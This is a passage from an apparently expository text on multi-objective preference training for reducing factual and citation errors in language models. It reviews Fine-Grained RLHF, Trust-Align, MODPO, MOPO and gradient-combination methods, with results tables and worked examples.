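A single reward for the whole answer would be +0.18, given after the last word, and would not show that the date was wrong. The separate rewards preserve the location of each error but not its kind, because the training algorithm receives only the last column. Fine-Grained RLHF therefore still uses a composite reward, but with many values per answer.

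Human judges compared the fine-grained model's answers to 200 test questions with those of a model trained on a single preference score. They rated the fine-grained model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and preferred them overall in 30.5% of cases, compared with 24.5% for the other model's. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevant and repetitive text. Some of the difference between the models may come from a weak baseline, since the single-score reward model matched human choices only 57.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the completeness reward model on its own task.

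### Changing the weights

Wu and colleagues retrained the model with three different weights on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed. In the table, the relevance and factuality scores are the shares of segments in which the reward models detected no error.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
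| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

A smaller weight on relevance made answers longer, more complete and more factual. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model penalises background taken from the passages, and that the language model makes more mistakes when it answers without that background.

The reward formula shows why changing the relevance weight by 0.1 matters so much. A true background sentence that the relevance model marks as irrelevant still gets +0.5 for factuality. With a relevance weight of 0.3, its total reward is +0.2 if it has no comma and −0.1 if a comma splits it into two sub-sentences. At 0.2, both totals are positive, so adding such sentences increases the reward. At 0.4, the total for the sentence with a comma is −0.3.

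Removing a reward altogether had larger effects, which the team measured on a separate development set. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, and average length rose from 102 to 179. Completeness rose from 0.266 to 0.742, but factuality fell from 82.5% to 77.1%. Without the factuality reward, the model answered directly and invented more. Relevance rose from 51.6% to 71.6%, but factuality fell to 64.0%, below the 73.5% measured before reinforcement learning. Without the completeness reward, completeness fell to 0.123, and the model gave short, mostly factual answers.

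The scores in both experiments come from the same reward models used in training, so they mainly show that the weights affect the properties those models measure. As a check, the team read 30 sets of answers from the three weightings and found that 24 followed the pattern in the table. Researchers have since used QA-Feedback to test other ways of combining objectives, including MODPO, a multi-objective version of DPO.

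### Three rewards for cited answers

Citations suit segment-level rewards because a program can check each one where it stands. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer from five retrieved passages. They first fine-tuned it on cited answers from ChatGPT, then applied three rewards of equal weight:

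- **Correctness**, for the whole answer. Each question comes with a list of expected answers or key statements. The model earns +0.2 for each item it includes and −0.2 for each it leaves out, and the total arrives at the last token.
- **Citation recall**, for each sentence. The sentence earns +0.2 if the cited passages together support it and −0.2 if they do not.
- **Citation precision**, for each citation. The closing bracket earns +0.2 if the citation is relevant, by the definition of Gao and colleagues, and −0.2 if it is redundant or unrelated.

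The citation decisions come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Despite its name, the correctness reward measures coverage, so it does not penalise an additional false claim. A response loses points for such a claim only if the cited passages fail to support the sentence.

Huang and colleagues also trained a comparison model that received the sum of the same three rewards at the last token, so any difference between the two models is due to where the rewards are placed. On ASQA, the model with rewards at their proper places gave 36.0% of the expected answers, with citation recall of 76.3% and citation precision of 72.4%. The comparison model gave 34.3% of the expected answers, with recall of 75.8% and precision of 70.1%.

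The gap was wider with rejection sampling, in which the model generates several candidates and trains on the best one. Choosing the best continuation sentence by sentence gave a citation precision of 74.4%, compared with 68.5% when choosing among 16 complete answers. The two methods also generate candidates differently, so placement alone may not explain the gap.

The best model was trained with rejection sampling and then reinforcement learning. On ELI5, a set of open-ended "how" and "why" questions, its citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and its citation precision from 45.7% to 60.2%, while the share of expected claims it covered fell from 12.0% to 11.5%. Coverage also fell on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists of names, but rose on ASQA.

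For the ablations, the team removed some of the rewards and trained a model on each dataset. Each cell lists three percentages: coverage of the expected answers, citation recall and citation precision.

| Rewards used | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 / 77.7 / 75.0 | 17.5 / 20.6 / 21.7 | 11.9 / 61.3 / 56.5 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 / 49.5 / 67.5 | 23.1 / 16.0 / 16.7 | 13.6 / 41.1 / 43.4 |
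| Citation rewards only | 39.8 / 79.4 / 75.7 | 12.6 / 20.3 / 21.5 | 11.2 / 62.9 / 58.5 |

On ASQA, the citation rewards raise citation recall by 28 points and lower coverage by one point. On QAMPARI, the model finds a quarter fewer answers with them than with the correctness reward alone. Some of those extra answers came from guessing, since the share of listed names that were right fell from 20.7% to 18.1% under the correctness reward alone. The same weights therefore produce a different trade-off on each dataset. No run removed only the citation recall reward or only the citation precision reward, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary.

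Better citations did not make the claims more accurate. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%. FActScore, which measures the accuracy of the claims, moved from 83.5% to 83.8%.

### Preference pairs around named errors

None of these citation rewards covers abstention, so when the passages lack the answer, the model still gains by answering from memory. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align, which adds refusals to the training signal and uses DPO throughout. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents found by a search. Trust-Align requires every answer to come from the supplied documents, so it penalises context errors even when the claim is true.

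The method defines five types of error. The counts in the table are for the flawed answers from which the team later chose the rejected ones. One answer can have several errors.

| Name in Trust-Align | What goes wrong | Kind of error | Count | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answer | Expected claims are missing | Omission | 14,783 | 0.40 |
| Over-responsiveness | The model answers although the documents lack the answer | Context error | 13,067 | 0.50 |
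| Excessive refusal | The model declines although the documents contain an answer | Unneeded refusal | 8,786 | 0.50 |
| Overcitation | Some citations are redundant | Citation error | 12,656 | 0.34 |
| Improper citation | The cited documents do not support the statement | Citation error | 9,592 | 0.26 |

Song, Sim and colleagues built the pairs in six steps:

1. They chose about 10,000 questions from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, favouring ones that a model rated as hard to answer without documents.
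2. They retrieved 100 documents for each question and picked five that covered the expected answers as well as all 100 did.
3. They mixed useful and useless documents in different proportions, which gave about 70,000 combinations of a question and its documents. In some, no document contained the answer.
4. GPT-4 wrote each preferred answer by joining the expected claims that the documents supported and adding citations. If the documents supported none of them, the preferred answer was a standard refusal.
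5. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the source datasets and had it answer all 70,000. Automatic checks found errors in 40,985 of its answers.
6. They ranked the flawed answers by severity and kept the worst half, for answerable and unanswerable questions alike. This left about 19,000 pairs.

The rejected answers are thus mistakes that a real model made, and the ranking selects the clearest of them. Other researchers instead alter the documents to contradict what the model learned in training. The severity of an answer is $\sum_i w_i e_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight in the table and $e_i$ measures how badly the answer commits error $i$. For the two refusal errors, $e_i$ is 0 or 1. For the other errors, $e_i$ is one minus the corresponding score. An answer that scores 0.5 for its claims and 0.5 for citation precision, with every sentence supported, has a severity of $0.40 \times 0.5 + 0.34 \times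 0.5 = 0.37$. An unneeded refusal ranks as worse because its refusal term alone contributes 0.50.

For the three graded errors, these weights match each error's share of the combined count. Inaccurate answers, for instance, make up 14,783 of 37,031, or 0.40. An error therefore ranks as more severe if LLaMA-2-7B made it more often, and the weights do not reflect any judgement about harm to the reader.

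### The mix of pairs as a set of weights

After this selection, DPO uses no weights at all, but the composition of the dataset has the same effect as weights. If $n_k$ of the $N$ pairs illustrate contrast $k$, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the average loss on those pairs, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, \mathcal{L}_k.$$

The share $n_k / N$ takes the place of an explicit weight. In Trust-Align, about a third of the flawed answers came from unanswerable questions, for which the preferred answer is a refusal. Keeping the worst half of each group leaves that share roughly unchanged, so about a third of the loss trains the model to refuse. That fraction results from how often the team left out useful documents and how often LLaMA-2-7B answered anyway, rather than from a decision about how much abstention matters.

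Each contrast's share of the pairs is only a rough guide to its influence on training. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly produce small updates, so an easy contrast soon has little effect, however many pairs illustrate it. A pair can also illustrate several contrasts.

Song, Sim and colleagues removed every unanswerable question from the training set. LLaMA-2-7B then answered every question in the ASQA test set, although the documents lacked the answer to 36% of them.

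### Results by component

The team measures performance with Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores:

- **Answer correctness.** The evaluator finds the share of the expected claims available in the documents that an answer contains, and adds up these shares over the answerable questions that the model answered. Dividing by the number of questions answered gives a precision. Dividing by the number of answerable questions gives a recall. The score is their harmonic mean.
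- **Refusals.** This is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing the unanswerable questions and one for answering the answerable ones.
- **Citations.** This is the harmonic mean of citation precision and citation recall, over answered questions only.

Suppose six of ten questions are answerable. A model answers five of the ten, including four of the answerable ones, and includes 75% of the available claims in each of those four. Its answer correctness has a precision of $3/5$ and a recall of $3/6$, for a score of 0.55. Its refusal score is 0.70. Refusing two answerable questions lowers both scores. If the citation score is 0.80, the Trust-Score is 0.68.

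The table shows results for LLaMA-3-8B in percent. FRONT is an earlier method for training models to cite documents. The middle row for each dataset shows supervised fine-tuning without DPO.

| Test set and training | Questions answered | Answer correctness | Refusals | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, FRONT | 99.1 | 62.3 | 41.6 | 66.1 | 56.7 |
| ASQA, supervised only | 69.0 | 52.4 | 66.1 | 81.0 | 66.5 |
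| ASQA, Trust-Align | 56.4 | 53.9 | 65.5 | 88.3 | 69.2 |
| QAMPARI, FRONT | 100.0 | 13.5 | 22.8 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| QAMPARI, supervised only | 24.2 | 33.9 | 71.1 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| QAMPARI, Trust-Align | 22.4 | 35.4 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| ELI5, FRONT | 99.5 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 44.7 | 27.2 |
| ELI5, supervised only | 23.6 | 22.6 | 65.1 | 46.9 | 44.8 |
| ELI5, Trust-Align | 15.5 | 20.8 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 44.9 |

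Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement over FRONT. The DPO step added 2.8 points of Trust-Score on ASQA, 4.0 on QAMPARI and almost nothing on ELI5. On all three datasets, it improved citations but slightly worsened the refusal score. The final model answered a smaller share of the questions in each dataset than the documents could answer, which was 64% for ASQA, 30% for QAMPARI and 21% for ELI5.

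Across nine models and three datasets, Trust-Align had a higher Trust-Score than every baseline in 26 of 27 comparisons and a higher refusal score in all 27. Answer correctness rose for all nine models on QAMPARI but for only two on ASQA. Song, Sim and colleagues attribute the falls to lost recall. LLaMA-3.2-3B answered 89.0% of the answerable ASQA questions after Trust-Align, compared with 98.7% after FRONT. They report that citations improved in 24 of the 27 comparisons, but their tables show a gain over the best baseline in 22, with all five falls on ELI5. The citation gains are also partly due to the metric, which covers only answered questions, so a model that declines when the documents are useless avoids the questions that are hardest to cite for.

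In an ablation on LLaMA-2-7B, the name of the error a preference pair targets is a poor guide to what the model learns from that pair. Each cell gives answer correctness, the refusal score and the citation score.

| Pairs left out | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 / 66.1 / 83.9 | 32.1 / 71.8 / 51.3 | 22.5 / 63.3 / 48.4 |
| Inaccurate answers | 53.3 / 63.7 / 81.2 | 33.6 / 71.4 / 46.2 | 23.5 / 63.6 / 38.3 |
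| Citation errors | 52.6 / 63.9 / 81.5 | 34.1 / 71.4 / 46.9 | 22.7 / 64.3 / 42.8 |
| Refusal errors | 53.6 / 63.3 / 81.9 | 34.4 / 71.4 / 48.1 | 22.9 / 64.1 / 41.2 |

Leaving out the inaccurate answers raised answer correctness on all three datasets, and it hurt citations more than leaving out the citation errors did. If each type of pair corrected its own error, the largest loss in each row would be in the matching score. The mismatch is probably because DPO responds to every difference between the preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers from a list of expected claims, and LLaMA-2-7B wrote the rejected ones unaided, so they differ in wording, length and citation style as well as in the named error.

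### Pairs on which several metrics agree

A more recent method makes the two answers in a pair as alike as possible. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, worked on one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. They often paired the two most probable summaries that a model found by beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts as it writes. These summaries may differ by only a few words.

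Two metrics that take little compute score both summaries in each pair. SBERTScore compares their meaning with that of the source document, and SummaC-Conv uses an NLI model to estimate whether the source supports them. Neither is reliable alone, but they tend to miss different errors. A pair enters the training set only if both metrics score the same summary higher, and standard DPO then trains the model on the remaining pairs. This rule discarded 27% to 37% of pairs.

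The rule keeps a pair only if one summary Pareto-dominates the other on the metrics. It needs no weights because it never trades one score off against another. But if one summary has fewer invented names and the other has fewer wrong numbers, the metrics may disagree, and the rule then discards the pair along with its information about that trade-off. Each remaining pair has a single label, so the method covers different kinds of error but does not balance them.

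Ye and colleagues evaluated the results with AlignScore, a metric they had not used for labelling. On news articles, BART, a small older model, improved from 61.9 to 86.6, while LLaMA-3.2-3B improved only from 86.1 to 88.7. They report that discarding disagreements improved performance further, though this filter raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in five, four of them on Reddit posts.

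The similarity of the summaries seems to matter at least as much. BART reached an AlignScore of only 72.0 when trained on much less similar pairs. This fits the Trust-Align ablation, since the model can learn little else from a pair that differs in little besides a factual detail.

Training on close preference pairs did not prevent omissions. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' summaries with those from before DPO and preferred the earlier ones in seven of eight settings. In explaining its choices, it cited details that the trained models had dropped.

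### When detectors confuse one error with another

Separate signals help only to the extent that the detectors can distinguish the errors. In QA-Feedback, the confusion starts with the annotation instructions, which allowed only one label per span and gave "irrelevant" priority over "false", so annotators did not check irrelevant text for truth. Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text made up 76% of all marked spans. When Wu and colleagues trained the factuality model, they skipped sentences whose only marked problem was relevance. The model still scores such sentences during reinforcement learning, where its score can outweigh the relevance penalty.

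The reward models also make mistakes. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, so a model that labelled every sentence error-free would have scored only about ten points lower on similar data. Its mistakes were often on sentences that paraphrased a passage instead of copying it. The relevance model was right 69.6% of the time, and its errors were mainly on background information. Both kinds of mistake could lead to higher rewards for copying or brevity than for a useful explanation.

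If detector $k$ carries weight $w_k$ and reports an error with probability $p_{ke}$ when a segment has feature $e$, the expected penalty for that feature is

$$\tilde{w}_e = \sum_k w_k\, p_{ke}.$$

In a hypothetical example, the penalty weights are 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for relevance. The factuality detector flags 80% of false claims and the relevance detector flags 10%, so the expected penalty for a false claim is 0.43. They flag useful background 20% and 40% of the time, respectively, for an expected penalty of 0.22. Doubling the factuality weight raises these penalties to 0.83 and 0.32. A developer who did this to reduce false claims would also get more omissions of useful background, and could mistake them for an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

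Citation checkers also merge different kinds of error. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 answers from their best model by hand, and their percentages correspond to 19 citation errors. In 12 of these, the model had misread the passages or combined them wrongly. Six were redundant citations, sometimes attached to an answer the model gave from memory when no passage was relevant. In the remaining one, the model had cited the wrong passage number for a correct statement. A misreading and a wrong passage number both receive −0.2 for citation recall, even though only the misreading requires changing the claim itself.

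Mistakes about whether a question is answerable do the most damage, because they reverse the preferred behaviour. Song, Sim and colleagues give the example of a question about how many state parks Virginia has, where the expected answer is 38. One retrieved document mentions "38 miles" of the Appalachian Trail but gives no number of state parks. Searching only for the string "38" would label the question answerable, and the training pair would then teach the model to prefer an answer of 38 over a justified refusal. Trust-Align therefore runs an NLI model after the string match. That model can also be wrong, and each error produces a training pair that rejects a justified refusal or prefers an unneeded one.

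## Combining several objectives in one training run

Detectors that distinguish between types of error give each answer several scores, but each update can move the model in only one direction, so training needs a rule for combining the scores. Most developers use a weighted sum, and most of the alternatives address a particular fault in it.

### What a weighted sum can and cannot select

Suppose three training runs produce models with the average precision and coverage below. A developer who gives precision a weight of $w$ and coverage a weight of $1-w$ picks the model with the highest weighted sum.

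| Model | Precision | Coverage | Total at $w = 0.5$ | Total at $w = 0.65$ | Total at $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.7225 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.6975 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.7225 | 0.67 |

C has the highest weighted score when $w$ is below 0.65, and A has the highest when $w$ is above 0.65. B never has the highest, because it beats C only when $w$ is above 0.7 and beats A only when $w$ is below 0.6. B is still on the Pareto front, because neither A nor C beats it on both measures. It lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line that joins A and C. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, list the failure to reach such points among the main limits of fixed weights.

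A developer can easily select B by using a constraint. If they choose the model with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.7, C is excluded and B has higher coverage than A.

Sending each prompt to A or C at random, with equal probability, gives an average precision of 0.775 and an average coverage of 0.625, both higher than B's. This weakens the case for B, but individual answers don't match these averages. Half typically leave out 70% of what the user asked for, and in the other half about two claims in five lack support.

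A single language model can behave like such a mixture because it samples its answers. If it could represent any distribution over answers, every mixture of achievable averages would also be achievable, so the front would have no dents and every point on it would be optimal for some set of weights. Dents appear when the options are more limited, for instance when a developer has only a few trained models to choose from or when training stops at a local optimum.

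A floor on average precision doesn't protect individual users either. Sending two prompts in seven to A and the rest to C gives an average precision of 0.70 and a coverage of 0.76, so this mixture meets the floor and beats B. To guarantee a minimum for each answer, the developer has to check each answer against it before averaging.

### MODPO: a weighted sum inside DPO

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which trains a model on a weighted sum of objectives without reinforcement learning. MODPO runs DPO on the preference pairs for one objective and adds the other objectives as a margin in the loss.

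Take two objectives, overall preference and factuality, with rewards $r_p$ and $r_f$ and weights $w_p$ and $w_f$ that add up to 1. The composite reward is $w_p r_p + w_f r_f$. As in ordinary DPO, the best solution of the penalised objective ties this reward to the ratio $\rho$ between the trained model's probability and the reference model's:

$$w_p\, r_p(x,y) + w_f\, r_f(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

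Solving for the preference reward gives

$$r_p(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_p}\left(\beta \log \rho(y) - w_f\, r_f(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)\right).$$

The preference pairs depend only on differences in $r_p$, so $Z(x)$ cancels again. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_p}\Big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) - w_f\,\Delta r_f\Big)\right)\right],$$

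where $\Delta r_f = r_f(x,y_w) - r_f(x,y_l)$. A separately trained reward model supplies $r_f$. Further objectives each add a term like $w_f\,\Delta r_f$, and with $w_f = 0$ the loss is ordinary DPO.

The margin weakens the push towards a preferred answer that is less factual. With equal weights and $\Delta r_f = -1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ starts at 1 instead of 0, so the factor that scales the update is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is more factual by the same amount, the factor is 0.73. If annotators prefer the less factual answer 73% of the time, the implied difference in $r_p$ is 1, so the two objectives cancel and the ideal model leaves the relative probabilities of the two answers unchanged.

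F-DPO's margin has the same form, with a binary factuality label in place of $r_f$. Apart from F-DPO's label swap, F-DPO and MODPO therefore both optimise a weighted sum of preference and factuality. In theory, MODPO reaches the same solution as reinforcement learning on the composite reward, so it changes the resources needed for training but not the available trade-offs.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on QA-Feedback with LLaMA-7B. They paired overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness and took the margins from the reward models that Wu and colleagues had released. For each pairing, they trained models with preference weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, then compared them with models trained by reinforcement learning on the same weighted sums.

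At similar distances from the reference model, MODPO had the better Pareto front in all three pairings. The gap was smallest for completeness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the discrete relevance and factuality rewards make reinforcement learning noisier than the continuous completeness score does. Giving more weight to one of the three properties did not significantly lower the overall preference score.

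The evidence for fewer factual errors is indirect. The team plotted the fronts without human evaluation, and the same reward models supplied the margins and graded the answers. Some models with a low preference weight copied passages from the source, which raises the factuality and completeness scores together. Copying could therefore have reduced the three-objective task to two objectives, so after a run with relevance, factuality and completeness, the team ran another with overall preference in place of completeness. The paper's other experiments concern helpfulness and harmlessness.

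The saving in computation is clearer. Training one question-answering model took 9.4 GPU hours with MODPO and 34.0 with reinforcement learning. The difference adds up because each new set of weights needs a new model. If the weights vary in steps of one third, three objectives require 10 models and five require 35. If each model took the same time, training all 35 would take about 330 GPU hours with MODPO and 1,190 with reinforcement learning.

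### MOPO: floors in place of weights

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, replace the weights with constraints. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective and sets a floor under each of the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\; p(\pi) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_k(\pi) \ge b_k \text{ for every } k.$$

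Here $p(\pi)$ is the probability that the model's answer beats a comparison answer on the primary objective, $q_k(\pi)$ is the same probability for secondary objective $k$, and $b_k$ is the floor. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the drift penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ to each constraint. The ideal ratio for answer $y$ is then

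$$\rho(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y)}{\tau}\right).$$

This is again a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the primary objective and $\lambda_k$ on each of the others. The developer sets a floor for each of these other objectives, and training adjusts its weight to meet it. The multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises while its objective is below the floor and falls towards zero when the objective is safely above it.

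For example, let coverage be the primary objective and precision the secondary one. One answer wins 60% of comparisons on coverage and 30% on precision. A second wins 50% on coverage and 60% on precision. With $\lambda = 0$, training favours the first answer because it has better coverage. When $\lambda$ exceeds one third, training favours the second.

Applying this to a language model takes three more steps:

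- **Cautious estimates.** The win rates come from a finite dataset, so a model could appear to meet a floor by chance. MOPO applies the constraint to a pessimistic estimate of each secondary score.
- **Weighted imitation.** The formula gives a ratio for each answer but no model to sample from. MOPO therefore trains the model to imitate the answers in the dataset, with more weight on those with a high $\rho$.
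- **Moving floors.** Workable floors are hard to know in advance. At regular intervals, the algorithm sets each one to a fixed fraction of the score that a recent version of the model achieved.

Moving floors give weaker protection than fixed ones. If each floor is 0.9 times the previous score, a score of 0.60 sets the next floor at 0.54. If the score then drops to 0.54, the next floor is 0.486. A developer who needs a fixed minimum for precision would have to hold $b_k$ constant.

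The most relevant test uses Reddit posts and their summaries. One reward model scores the absence of hallucinations, which was the primary objective, and another scores faithfulness to the post. Both concern context errors. The baselines were MODPO and three others:

- Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which puts reward values in the model's context
- PARM, a single model that takes the desired balance as an input
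- DPO on only those pairs for which both reward models prefer the same summary, a rule similar to the one Ye and colleagues use

Each cell in the table gives the normalised "no hallucination" score and then the "faithful" score, with one standard deviation over five runs.

| Model | RiC | PARM | MODPO | DPO on agreed pairs | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.40 ± 0.06 / 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.39 ± 0.05 / 0.41 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.07 / 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.03 / 0.35 ± 0.05 | 0.42 ± 0.04 / 0.39 ± 0.05 |
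| OpenChat-v3.5 | 0.55 ± 0.05 / 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.04 / 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.03 / 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.04 / 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.01 / 0.49 ± 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 ± 0.03 / 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.04 / 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.02 / 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.04 / 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.05 / 0.52 ± 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.45 ± 0.04 / 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.02 / 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.03 / 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.39 ± 0.05 / 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.02 / 0.46 ± 0.02 |
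| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.50 ± 0.03 / 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.56 ± 0.04 / 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.01 / 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.02 / 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.02 / 0.55 ± 0.03 |

MOPO had a higher "no hallucination" score than every baseline on all five models, and a higher "faithful" score on all but phi-1.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, where PARM scored higher. Many of these leads are small. On the primary objective, MOPO's one-standard-deviation range overlaps the best baseline's for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. MOPO outperformed MODPO more consistently, with higher averages on both scores for all five models. A variant of MOPO that replaces the multipliers with a penalty near the floor scored within 0.05 of these results.

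Agnihotri and colleagues report the best result over several choices of weights for the baselines RiC, PARM and MODPO, which favours those baselines. But the two objectives overlap so much that a model can often improve both at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether floors help with a harder conflict, such as precision against coverage. In a separate test with limits on answer length, average length stayed within the required range, so the method can at least enforce a constraint on an average.

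### When updates conflict

Gradient methods keep a separate loss for each objective and combine the resulting updates. The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training takes a small step in the opposite direction. Two objectives conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, because a small step against either gradient lowers that objective's loss but raises the other's.

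A two-parameter model can show the problem. Let the gradient be $g_1 = (4, 0)$ for a loss on precision pairs and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ for a loss on coverage pairs. If a training step moves the parameters against a combined vector $d$, loss $i$ changes by about $-g_i \cdot d$ times the step size. The table gives the changes for three ways of choosing $d$.

| Rule | Combined vector $d$ | Change in precision loss | Change in coverage loss |
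|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.50, 0.50) | −6.00 | +1.00 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | −3.76 | −0.12 |

With equal weights, the larger gradient determines the update direction, and the model gets worse at coverage. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead chooses non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 and make the combined vector as short as possible. Here the coefficients are 0.23 for precision and 0.77 for coverage. The resulting direction gives the largest possible improvement to whichever objective improves least. If the shortest vector is zero, no small step can improve every objective at once, and training has reached a Pareto-critical point.

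Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) stays closer to the average gradient $g_0$. It searches within a limited distance of $g_0$ for the direction with the best worst-case improvement:

$$\max_{d}\; \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

A $c$ of zero gives the ordinary average, and a larger $c$ allows a bigger correction. In the example, CAGrad keeps over half of the progress on precision and turns the loss of coverage into a slight gain.

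Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted CAGrad to preference training. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-critical point, including one with a balance the developer did not want. Their method, RACO, instead starts from an average that uses weights chosen by the developer. They found that CAGrad's correction could then lean too far towards the objective with the smaller weight, so RACO caps each coefficient in the correction at that objective's weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the cap changes correction coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.2, so the correction leans towards the first objective instead of the second. RACO then rescales the correction to its previous length, so the cap has no effect if only one objective had a nonzero coefficient.

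Chen, Li and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, RACO can converge only to stationary points of the weighted loss. The correction changes the path that training takes and may change which stationary point it reaches, but the choice of weights still matters.

Their experiments cover three pairs of objectives, of which one directly concerns factual errors:

- **Quality and faithfulness** in summaries of Reddit posts. Two judge models scored summaries of 2,000 test posts, and RACO had the better front for both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its lead was largest with very unequal weights. This is evidence about context errors, although the team reported it as a plotted front with no effect sizes in the text.
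- **Quality and conciseness** in the same summaries. In 60% of the 92,858 training examples, the better summary was also the longer one, so the two objectives asked for opposite updates. RACO improved both, whereas the baselines generally improved the heavier objective at the expense of the other. The quality label already merges coherence, accuracy and coverage, so this test can't separate false claims from omissions.
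- **Helpfulness and harmlessness** in replies to risky requests. RACO had a better trade-off than the baselines in most settings, but the test did not measure factual accuracy.

MGDA has another weakness, which is that it favours objectives with small gradients. A gradient is often small because training has nearly finished with that objective. Vári-Kakas and colleagues therefore calculate the coefficients from each gradient divided by its loss and apply them to the original gradients:

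$$\min_{c_1, \dots, c_k \ge 0}\; \left\| \sum_i c_i \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i} \right\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i = 1.$$

This method is called MGDA-Decoupled. Suppose coverage is nearly learnt, with a loss of 0.05 and a gradient of length 0.1, while precision has a loss of 0.6 and a gradient of length 0.5. If the gradients are at right angles, MGDA gives precision a coefficient of 0.04 and MGDA-Decoupled gives it 0.85. An earlier fix scales every gradient to length 1 before choosing the coefficients. This removes MGDA's bias towards small gradients but treats objectives that are nearly learnt the same as those that are not.

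On a toy problem with two parameters, where both objectives had the same optimum, MGDA-Decoupled came close to it in 265 steps. An equally weighted sum took 1,201 steps, and standard MGDA stalled. A weighted sum can therefore slow training even when no trade-off is necessary.

The division by loss assumes that each loss can fall to about zero, which does not hold when labels are noisy. If a fact-checker reverses a quarter of the pairs at random, the lowest average loss a model can achieve on new pairs is about 0.56, not far below the starting value of 0.69. The method could then keep giving weight to an objective after the model has learned all it can from it.

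Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each prompt has four answers with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They turned each rating into its own set of preference pairs. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the highest-rated answer in the dataset. The table shows net win rates on truthfulness, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

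| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | −54.9 |
| DPO on the sum of the four ratings | 11.1 | −51.7 |
| Four losses, equal weights | 11.9 | −51.7 |
| MGDA with gradients of length 1 | 11.0 | −51.0 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 12.2 | −51.4 |

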